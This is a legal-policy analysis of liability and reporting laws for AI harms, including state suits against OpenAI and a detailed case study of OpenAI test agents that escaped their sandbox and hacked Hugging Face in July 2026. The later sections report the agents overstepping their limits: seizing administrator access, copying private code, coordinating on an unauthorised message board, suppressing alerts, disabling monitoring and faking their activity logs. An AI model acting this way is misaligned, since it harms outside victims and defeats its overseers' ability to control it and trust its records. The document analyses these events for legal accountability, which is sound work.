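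Product liability makes the maker or seller pay for harm from a defective product. It is strict in principle, meaning the victim need not prove carelessness. But when the complaint concerns a product's design, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm, which reopens much of the question of whether the maker took enough care. Courts must also decide whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, over the death of a 14-year-old user. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on whether the app was a product.

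A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares, such as public health or safety. Government lawyers usually bring these claims, and they can ask a court to order the defendant to stop and sometimes to pay for repairing the damage.

Consumer protection statutes forbid unfair or deceptive business practices. A state can often sue under them without proving that a particular person was hurt, which makes them useful against a company that has exaggerated its product's safety.

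| Claim | What the plaintiff must show | Who usually sues | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Lack of reasonable care caused the harm | The victim | The victim |
| Product liability | A defect in a product caused the harm | The victim | The victim |
| Public nuisance | Unreasonable interference with a public right | State or local government | Government, often to repair the damage |
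| Consumer protection | An unfair or deceptive business practice | The state, sometimes customers | The state, as penalties; customers, as refunds |

### Proving fault and causation for a model

Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to write malware that shuts down a hospital's network for four days, and a patient dies. The patient's family sues the chatbot's developer for negligence.

The family would first have to find out which model the criminal used, and he may have used more than one. It would then have to show that the attack would not have happened without the model's help, which would be difficult if he could have found similar code on a public forum. Courts often hold that a deliberate crime by someone else breaks the link between a careless act and the harm, unless the defendant should have foreseen the crime. A developer that had published tests showing that its model could write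 such code would find it harder to argue that the attack was unforeseeable, so publishing these tests can increase its legal risk.

Fault is also hard to prove. Engineers usually cannot trace a harmful answer to particular weights, and the same request may produce a harmful answer one day and a refusal the next. Courts have little settled industry practice against which to measure a developer's care. The developer holds most of the evidence, including the logs, the test results and the emails about when to release the model. A plaintiff can demand this evidence once a lawsuit is under way, but needs money and expert witnesses to use it.

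American negligence law rarely compensates a business for financial loss unless someone was injured or property was damaged. If an AI agent disabled a parts supplier for a week, a factory that had to stop work might recover nothing.

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Without this rule, a developer whose agent broke into a database could have tried to defend itself by arguing that nobody instructed the agent to do so.

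The bill leaves every other defence in place. The developer can still dispute that its system caused the damage, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or blame someone else's carelessness. The victim still has to prove the case and faces the same difficulty with evidence.

### Fines and compensation

A fine punishes a company but doesn't compensate the people it harmed, because the money goes to the state. Suppose a developer breaks its published safety framework and one of its agents then costs a hospital $40 million. Under SB 53, California's Attorney General could seek up to $1 million for the violation. The hospital would receive none of it and would have to sue for its losses under ordinary law. The state could fine the developer for breaking its framework even if nobody had been harmed.

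All three state frontier laws rely on penalties of this kind. A protected employee in California can sue over retaliation, but none of the three laws lets people sue over harm caused by a model. New York's expressly bars private suits over violations.

The laws may still help victims indirectly. SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place, so an injured person can sue for negligence and offer the developer's broken promise as evidence of carelessness. California's Evidence Code also presumes negligence when a defendant breaks a statute and thereby causes the kind of harm the statute was meant to prevent. Nobody has tested whether this presumption applies to a law that mainly requires disclosure. A victim would also have trouble showing that a developer broke a promise if its framework is vague.

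### The case for special liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, made a detailed case for stronger liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The main advantage of liability is that the government does not have to know which safeguard works. Officials writing a safety rule have to choose among methods that engineers dispute. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has reason to find the cheapest effective safeguard itself, and to keep looking as its models change. Liability can also apply to a model that the company never releases, or to one below every compute threshold.

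Strict liability suits this purpose better than negligence because the court has to establish only that the developer's system caused the harm. It doesn't have to decide what a reasonable developer would have done, which is the same problem the regulator faces. American law already imposes strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting, where serious risk remains even if everyone is careful. Weil argues that courts could put the training and deployment of advanced AI systems in the same class, though none has done so.

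Liability will not deter a company whose managers think the chance of a catastrophe is zero, however large the potential damages. By contrast, a requirement to run tests or install a particular safeguard applies whether or not the company believes the danger is real. Money is also a poor remedy for mass deaths, so liability for the worst risks is useful almost entirely for preventing them, which depends on whether the company could pay.

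### A company that cannot pay

Suppose a developer with assets of $10 billion runs a system that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected cost to the public is $1 billion a year.

Even if the developer were certain to lose in court, it could pay no more than its $10 billion. Its expected cost is therefore $10 billion divided by 1,000, or $10 million a year. Other people bear the remaining $990 million, 99 percent of the total. Lawyers call a company in this position judgment-proof.

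Suppose a safeguard costing $100 million a year would halve the risk. It would save the public $500 million a year but the developer only $5 million. A company that considered only its own finances would not buy it.

A company with assets A that could cause a harm H greater than A bears only the fraction A/H of the expected cost. A developer with $200 billion in assets would bear a fifth of the expected cost of a $1 trillion harm. If the worst possible harm were $5 billion, it could pay in full, and ordinary liability would give it the right incentive. The problem is therefore mainly with the rare, enormous harms that frontier laws call catastrophic.

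The developer has even less incentive to add the safeguard if victims might lose in court. If victims could prove their case only half the time, the developer's expected cost would fall to $5 million and the safeguard would save it just $2.5 million.

### Proposed remedies

Compulsory insurance would increase the money available to pay for harm. American nuclear power is the usual model. Each site must carry about $500 million of insurance, and after a larger accident all the reactor operators contribute to a common pool, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. In return, the law limits their liability. If the developer in the example had to buy $50 billion of cover, the insurer's average payout would be $50 million a year, and the premium would be at least that much. The developer could also still lose $10 billion of its own, which adds an average of $10 million a year, so it would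 bear about $60 million of the $1 billion average annual cost.

An insurer could also inspect its customer and charge less for better safeguards, which would make it a private regulator with its own money at stake. But halving the risk would save this developer only about $30 million, far less than the safeguards cost. Insurers also have no history of AI catastrophes to base premiums on, and some have begun excluding generative AI from ordinary business policies. If no insurer sold the cover, requiring developers to buy it would amount to a ban.

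Weil proposes collecting the remaining cost earlier, through punitive damages for near misses. Courts add punitive damages to compensation, normally to punish bad conduct. Weil would use them when a model does modest damage through a failure that could have led to a catastrophe. Suppose the developer has one such near miss every two years on average. If each cost it $1.98 billion in punitive damages, its expected cost would rise by $990 million a year, exactly the amount it would otherwise ignore. If the safeguard also halved the near misses, it would now save the company about $500 million a year, five times what it costs. The company could afford each award, but not a $1 trillion judgment.

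Current law would make such awards difficult. California allows punitive damages only where there is clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice, so an honest mistake would not qualify. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution, and it has since forbidden juries to punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case. If the near miss did $50 million of damage, a $1.98 billion award would be about 40 times the compensation, and an award at nine times would be $450 million. If the developer faced a $450 million award every two years, halving the risk would save it about $118 million a year, just enough to justify the safeguard. A weaker version of the proposal could therefore still change behaviour, though this depends on the numbers assumed here. A court would also have to estimate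 the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

Strict liability would remove the need to prove fault, which matters most when a careful company could still cause great harm. It doesn't help when a company runs out of money to compensate victims, so its supporters usually want insurance or punitive damages as well.

### Objections

Developers say that heavy liability would discourage useful research, and there is an economic basis for this. A company that discovers a drug or a better battery with its model keeps only part of the benefit, and the public gets the rest. If the company had to bear all the costs, it might abandon work that was worthwhile overall. The objection is strongest against liability for every mistake a chatbot makes, and weaker against liability confined to catastrophic risks and near misses, because a company whose work poses little risk of disaster would then pay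 little.

Open models are harder to fit into a liability regime, because strict liability could make developers pay for harm that others cause with weights the developers no longer control. A university laboratory might stop publishing models. Supporters of liability can reply that developers should be more careful about releases they cannot reverse. A legislature could exempt noncommercial releases, as the European Union has done, though releasing a model for free does not make it less dangerous.

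Lawsuits are slow. The oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, and the courts did not settle the punitive damages until 2008. A frontier developer may replace its model several times while a case about the first one is still in its early stages, and the company may have changed hands by the end. Liability deters harm before a judgment only if managers expect one. Courts can act faster with an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, but then a judge has to choose the safeguard, which removes the main advantage of liability.

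### SB 1047 and the federal bills

California came close to adopting special liability for frontier AI developers in 2024. The enrolled text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The reasonable-care requirement was a negligence standard, not strict liability. To decide whether a developer had met it, a court could have compared the developer's safety protocol with those of companies that had built similarly powerful models and considered how well the developer had investigated the risks.

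Besides penalties based on the cost of computing, the Attorney General could have sought an injunction, monetary damages, punitive damages and legal fees. Contract terms that shifted liability for a violation onto customers would have been void. If affiliated companies had arranged their corporate structure to avoid liability, a court would have had to hold them jointly liable. This would have stopped a rich parent company from escaping payment by placing a dangerous model in a subsidiary with no money, but it would not have helped if the whole group could not pay.

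Under the act, the developer of an open model would have remained responsible for reasonable safeguards on copies that other people had modified slightly. Someone who retrained a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. The act would have excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere.

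Victims could not have sued under SB 1047 itself, but they could still have sued under existing law, which the bill preserved. The bill would have sent penalties to a state enforcement fund and did not explain how any damages would reach the people harmed. In his veto message, Governor Newsom criticised the bill's choice of models but did not object to its liability clauses. The bill's successor, SB 53, nevertheless omitted the general duty of care, the damages and the rule on affiliated companies.

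Some bills in Congress would extend liability and others would restrict it. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal claim for harm from defective design, inadequate warnings or an unreasonably dangerous condition. Individuals, state attorneys general and the federal government could sue. The act would also limit the use of contract terms to escape liability.

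The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect a developer from civil suits when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses its system and makes a mistake that harms a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish documents explaining how the system works and where it fails. The protection would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct. Lummis assumes that a trained professional can judge the system's answer before acting on it. That is reasonable for a diagnosis, but it would make no sense for an agent that acts by itself, which the bill was not written to cover.

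An earlier bill, which Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2023, would have clarified that section 230, the federal law that protects websites from most suits over what their users post, does not cover claims about generative AI. Courts have not settled the question, although a chatbot's answer is much harder to describe as a user's post than a forum comment is. Congress has passed none of these bills, and the two from 2025 will lapse when its session ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first.

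### Europe's two directives

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make liability for AI harm easier to prove. It would have required member states to change their laws so that courts could order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Liability would still have required fault, but once a victim proved it, the court could have presumed that the fault caused the system's harmful output unless the company disproved this. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so claims based on fault still depend on 27 national laws.

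The other reform, the Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853), survived. It replaces a 1985 law and applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so European courts will not have to decide the question that the Florida judge faced. Liability is strict, and a company cannot exclude it by contract.

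The directive also adopts much of the withdrawn proposal's approach to evidence. A court can order the company to disclose relevant documents. It must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses, or if the product violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

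For frontier risks, the directive leaves a good deal uncovered:

- Only individuals can claim, for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property or data. A company that AI agents have hacked cannot use it.
- A company can escape liability by showing that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect.
- Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, though a business that builds it into its own product is liable.

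If the malware in the hospital example had struck in Munich, the patient's family could try to claim against the chatbot's developer under the directive, while the hospital would have to rely on German law. The family would still need to show that the chatbot was defective, even though a criminal had misused it. A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, including in foreseeable use. The Court of Justice has not yet decided how that test applies to a general-purpose model.

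### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Reuters called it the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks by the company's agents. The complaint names OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit; OpenAI Group PBC, the business it oversees; and 100 unnamed defendants whom the state may identify later. The state makes its allegations "on information and belief", a standard phrase for facts a plaintiff doesn't know firsthand, and no court has ruled on them.

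Neither of the state's two claims is under SB 53. One is under the Unfair Competition Law, a consumer protection statute. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, but it removed safeguards during tests and broke its own internal policies. The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped the testing environment. The company learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

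The other claim is public nuisance. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that California asks the court to weigh the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users against the social value of unsafe testing. The state objects that other people must pay to protect themselves from OpenAI's experiments.

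The most quoted allegation in California's complaint against OpenAI is that the company "recently admitted" to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint counts only 27 such incidents that OpenAI had reported publicly. Rijo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents*, noticed that the state's documents differ slightly. Bonta's press release called the Hugging Face attack one of at least 80 "cyber incidents", but the complaint counts losses of control and describes only some of them as attacks on outsiders. Because the figure of 80 comes from OpenAI, it is better evidence of how often the company's controls failed than of how much damage resulted.

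*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists incidents alleged in the complaint at the software repository RubyGems, the German website DseWiki and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Agents also allegedly took data from Australian government websites. In another case they gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems, including the one that stores its passwords and keys. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that agents entered their systems. The state says some of the agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

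The complaint also relies on what OpenAI has published since the attack. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cites the company's October disclosure that agents working inside OpenAI had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its later finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

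Bonta had served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes it as part of a continuing investigation. The state alleges that OpenAI replied with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the accusation that the company withheld "the full universe of incidents" it knew about. If that is true, even a regulator with the power to sue could not get a full account, which is an argument for the inspection powers that SB 53 lacks.

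California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged misconduct and test its models safely. It also seeks restitution (the return of money or property gained through unfair competition), disgorgement (the surrender of profits), and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* says that the state also wants monetary damages, but the complaint's title does not mention them. The suit would therefore not compensate Hugging Face or the other alleged victims, who would have to bring their own claims.

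The size of the penalties depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, the two named defendants would together owe at most $400,000. California courts can count misleading statements instead. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, after the trial judge counted some 275,000 violations. OpenAI's public assurances about testing reached a very large audience, so the same approach could produce penalties far above $400,000. The order on how to test models may matter more to the company than any penalty, since it could slow research.

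OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions. He added that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) also reports that OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised to test agents in more isolated environments.

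Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed similar failures, in which their systems broke into places where they should not have been. That supports OpenAI's complaint about unequal treatment, but a practice can be unlawful even if every company in the industry follows it. OpenAI has a better argument on nuisance, because courts disagree about how far the doctrine extends. In 2017, a California appeal court held paint companies responsible for promoting lead paint for use in homes, and the companies later settled for $305 million. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids because it would not apply nuisance law to the sale of a lawful product. California's case against OpenAI is closer to traditional nuisance than either, since it concerns harm that allegedly escaped from the company's own premises. OpenAI could still reply that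 testing a model without safeguards is how a developer learns what it can do before the public gets it.

### Suits over chatbot harm

Most of the litigation against OpenAI concerns what ChatGPT has told its users. Florida was the first state to sue, on 1 June 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports ten claims, including negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General's Office also asks the court to hold Sam Altman personally liable.

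Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the eight complaints, which the states filed separately but with the same counsel. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it was harmful, particularly to children. Their examples include help with violence and suicide, and dangerous medical advice. Iowa added a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), the states also want the courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. A consumer protection suit is an odd way to settle that question, and a state judge would have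 little guidance on what counts as proof.

OpenAI replied that its protections for young users lead the industry and that it wants rules for all AI companies, "not just one company", according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The article also reports that the states are following a strategy that won $942 million from Meta, so a settlement may be more likely than a trial.

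Oregon sued OpenAI on 17 November, the day after California did. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026) reports that the state alleges negligence, unjust enrichment, public nuisance and breaches of its trade practices law, and claims losses of at least $2.035 billion. The state based that sum on how many Oregon children use ChatGPT or have access to it, and will have to prove the losses at trial.

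Private plaintiffs have filed dozens of suits, and California courts are handling many of them as one coordinated proceeding. Some were filed by families of people who killed themselves after long conversations with ChatGPT. More than 30 other suits concern the Tumbler Ridge shooting. British Columbia's government sued separately in September, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). To succeed on that point, the plaintiffs will probably have to persuade a court to recognise a duty to warn strangers about a user.

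## The July 2026 Hugging Face attack tested against each law

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had no part in the tests. The attack injured nobody, and OpenAI had never planned to release the model that carried out most of it. For these reasons, many of the rules that lawmakers had written for frontier AI did not cover the attack. In August, California said that its law had not required OpenAI to report it.

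### What happened and what OpenAI knew

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran the tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the models off the internet. It had switched off the safeguards that limit hacking by its public models, so the results would show the full abilities of the models it was testing. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI said the models got onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material useful for the tests, and broke in to get it, though nobody had told them to.

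The agents ran their own code in Hugging Face's live systems, gained administrator control of some of them and copied four private code repositories. KQED reported that Hugging Face had counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Most of the activity came from agents running on a research model that only a few OpenAI staff used. Others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on sale with safeguards in place.

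Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without identifying OpenAI as the source. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its tests. On 20 July it found that its agents were the likely attackers, told Hugging Face and began to contain them. OpenAI (2026) informed the public on 21 July.

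OpenAI saw signs of trouble weeks before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to a cyber test but decided not to stop the test. On 5 July, investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software server. OpenAI took the server offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed cyber tests two days later. It has since conceded that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

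METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published their own review on the same day as OpenAI's report. About 1,200 agents had found an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

OpenAI requested the review and set its limits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says it covered 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local gives 26 June to 13 July. Both periods leave out the signs in May. The reviewers also agreed not to judge how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated the failure, so their findings are good evidence of what the agents did, but not of whether the company should have stopped them.

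### If Biden's order had still stood

If the research model exceeded the computing threshold, Biden's order would have required OpenAI to tell the Commerce Department about it when planning the training. OpenAI would also have had to report the results of tests like this one, because the order's interim list of reportable subjects included the ability to exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI could hardly have reported the results honestly without mentioning that the agents had attacked another company.

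The order set no deadline for reporting a particular event. The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not adopted the rule when Trump revoked the order. With quarterly reports, officials might not have received a report on the attack until October, long after the public knew about it. The order gave them no power to stop the tests and did not require anyone to warn Hugging Face.

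### Why California's threshold was not met

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Comparing the facts with the law's four kinds of critical safety incident largely supports his conclusion.

The categories for theft of or tampering with model weights and for loss of control both require a death or bodily injury. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt. This part of the law might have applied without the late amendments that limited some categories to actual harm.

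Another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The attack resembled the dangers on the law's list, since the agents evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But nothing suggests that the damage came near the law's thresholds for catastrophic risk. California Compute's *SB53 APCP analysis* (2025) shows that the law excludes lost equity value, so a fall in the value of Hugging Face's shares would not count towards the $1 billion damage threshold. To include the attack, officials would have had to read the category as covering smaller harms of the same type, and Snow's conclusion implies that they did not.

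The deception category is harder to dismiss because it requires no harm. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined it for the Institute for Law & AI shortly after the attack. They split it into three conditions:

- The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought this possible but unproven, because public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.
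- The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it. They thought the attack arguably met this condition, since OpenAI was testing hacking ability and not whether its agents would deceive the company.
- The deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. They considered this the hardest condition to satisfy, because the financial harm was limited and the attack was a long way from mass injury.

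The August reports strengthen the case on the first condition. Mission Local reported that METR found agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which is much clearer evidence of deception than anything public in July. OpenAI also called the attack the first known case of a group of automated agents "acting offensively without authorization". That supports the view that catastrophic risk had increased, though describing a new danger does not concede that it meets a legal definition.

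Snow spoke 16 days before those reports appeared. His conclusion was reasonable on the public facts, but the deception category deserved another look afterwards. Arnold and Llerena identify the law's underlying fault, which is that a developer must establish contested facts about deception and risk before it owes the state a report, even though the report is meant to reveal such facts.

New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws would have left OpenAI in the same doubtful position had they been in force. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced three days after OpenAI made the connection, would have been clearer. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the bill counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident even if it causes no harm.

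### How the deadlines would have worked

Suppose the attack had counted and the reporting period had started on 20 July. New York's 72 hours would have ended on 23 July and California's 15 days on 4 August. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July beat both dates, so neither deadline would have brought the news forward. An earlier start would have changed more:

| What OpenAI knew | Start | After 72 hours | After 15 days |
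|---|---|---|---|
| A team had seen agents reach the internet without permission | 26 May | 29 May | 10 June |
| Staff had traced a security alarm to a cyber test | 27 June | 30 June | 12 July |
| Agents had taken administrator control of an internal server | 5 July | 8 July | 20 July |
| Its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | 20 July | 23 July | 4 August |

SB 53 would not have required a report on any of the first three events unless they met the conditions on deception. If a law had covered loss of control without injury and set a 72-hour deadline, officials could have received a report on 8 July, three days before the attack began. With a 15-day deadline, OpenAI could have waited until the attack was over to report.

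An early report might not have stopped the attack. The Office of Emergency Services had no power to halt a test, and a short notice about an internal server might not have alarmed anyone. OpenAI would have had to file the report well before the 72-hour deadline to give the state a reason to ask questions before testing resumed on 7 July.

The definition OpenAI itself proposed in August would not have helped with the timing either. It covers the attack on Hugging Face, but it applies only to breaches of a third party's security, so it probably leaves out the seizure of OpenAI's own internal server.

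### The European rules

The EU AI Act applied more clearly because GPT-5.6 Sol was involved. The act's duties on general-purpose models cover models on the European market, and OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that the act did not cover a model it had not released, though that argument would have depended on the disputed rules about internal use.

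It is less certain whether the attack was a "serious incident". It caused no death and did not permanently disrupt critical infrastructure. Hugging Face could argue that the theft of its code was serious harm to property, but it is unclear under the act whether data counts as property. If the agents took personal data, the attack might also have breached EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

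The voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, avoids some of this uncertainty by setting a separate five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. Counting from 20 July, an initial report would have been due on 25 July. OpenAI notified the European authorities, as GovAI reported in September.

OpenAI also had reason to reconsider its safety case for GPT-5.6 Sol, because agents running on that model had entered Hugging Face's systems. Under the code, OpenAI would have to update its report on the model if the safety case no longer held. The Commission could not fine anyone in July because its enforcement powers began on 2 August. From that date it could demand documents from OpenAI, which California's emergency office could not do.

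### Rules on internal use

SB 53's duties on internal use were in force during the attack, but they probably had little effect on the research model. OpenAI's framework had to describe a review of safeguards for models that the company uses "extensively", and a model that only a few researchers used might not have met that threshold.

If OpenAI sent the state a summary of its internal-use risks at the end of June and followed the law's three-month schedule, the attack would have appeared in the next summary, at the end of September. Even then, the company could argue that testing the agents did not count as internal use.

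California's Attorney General could have sued under SB 53 if OpenAI had broken its published framework. The California Department of Justice sued under other laws in November. It accuses OpenAI of breaking internal policies, which would matter under SB 53 only if the company's framework contained the same promises.

New York would have known from OpenAI's registration that the company developed frontier models, but not that this research model existed. In Illinois, an outside auditor would have compared OpenAI's conduct with its framework once a year. An audit that started in January might have missed all the signs, because the first appeared in May. Of the American measures, only Biden's order would have required OpenAI to disclose the model before the attack.

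### What Hugging Face was owed

None of these laws required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Developers must report to a state office under SB 53 and to the AI Office under the European rules, and they had to report to the Commerce Department under Biden's order. Data breach laws usually require the company that lost the data to notify people. Hugging Face therefore went public first and spent four days without an explanation from OpenAI.

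The attack also affected customers of two other companies. OpenAI found that agents had stored material for the attack in an account belonging to a customer of another online service. They had also broken into a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal and used it to reach Hugging Face. A small business in that position may have no security staff to notice an intruder, so a duty to notify victims would matter more to it than to Hugging Face.

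None of the laws would compensate Hugging Face either, so it would have to sue under ordinary law. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets some hacking victims sue, but it mainly covers intentional intrusions, and OpenAI did not intend this attack. A negligence claim looks more promising because of the warnings in May, June and early July. OpenAI could still argue that Hugging Face suffered only financial loss, which American negligence law often does not compensate. Hugging Face may not want to sue, since the two companies announced in July that they were working together on the incident.

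### Whether SB 1047 would have covered it

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills and was running for Congress at the time, told Mission Local he believed the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. The text the Legislature passed in 2024 mostly supports him on reporting.

SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours of any "artificial intelligence safety incident". Two of the listed types fit the attack and do not require an injury: a model acting autonomously "other than at the request of a user", and a critical failure of the developer's technical or administrative controls. OpenAI had asked the agents to solve a test, and they broke into another company without being asked.

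However, the bill also required the incident to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, its term for disasters such as mass casualties. OpenAI could have argued that the attack revealed an existing danger without adding to it. A regulator could have replied that several hundred uncontrolled agents holding stolen credentials made a larger disaster more likely while they were active. The regulator has the better argument, but the requirement is close to the catastrophic risk condition that makes SB 53's deception category doubtful. Wiener's bill would not have required proof of deception, but there would still have been some room to dispute the risk.

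The bill was also stricter about timing. The 72 hours would have started once a developer knew enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. If OpenAI knew enough when it found the seized server on 5 July, its report would have been due on 8 July.

SB 1047 would have done less to prevent the attack than its supporters sometimes suggest. Its ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk exempted use solely for training or "reasonable evaluation", so OpenAI could have run the tests, though it could have faced a dispute over whether testing with the safeguards off in a weak sandbox was reasonable.

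Before training began, OpenAI would also have had to build in a way to shut its models down promptly. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the family of research models by 23 July, three days after it identified the likely cause, but then found another version still running on 29 July. It was shutting the models down in stages rather than testing an emergency switch, but the delay shows why lawmakers wanted companies to prepare one.

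The Attorney General could also have sought a fine, because the agents had copied private code and the bill listed theft of property among the harms that allowed one. He would still have had to prove that OpenAI had breached one of its duties under the bill. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI also told Mission Local that the bill would have required audits and further measures against loss of control. An auditor might have found the weaknesses in OpenAI's testing environment, though nobody can show that it would have done so in time.

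### The case for a narrow trigger

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the limits of SB 53, telling Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". AI developers are attractive targets for ordinary hackers, and a state emergency office would gain little from reports of every stolen password. Governor Newsom's office added that the law could be updated as threats changed.

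Definitions are also hard to write. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points to the 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. Under a vague rule, companies could report too much out of caution, or too little by interpreting the rule in their favor.

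After the victim made the Hugging Face attack public, OpenAI published far more about it than SB 53 would have required, though it had no legal duty to report it. Mission Local also described an earlier incident in May, when OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website, which remained undisclosed until Reuters reported it in September. Voluntary disclosure worked much better for the attack that people already knew about.

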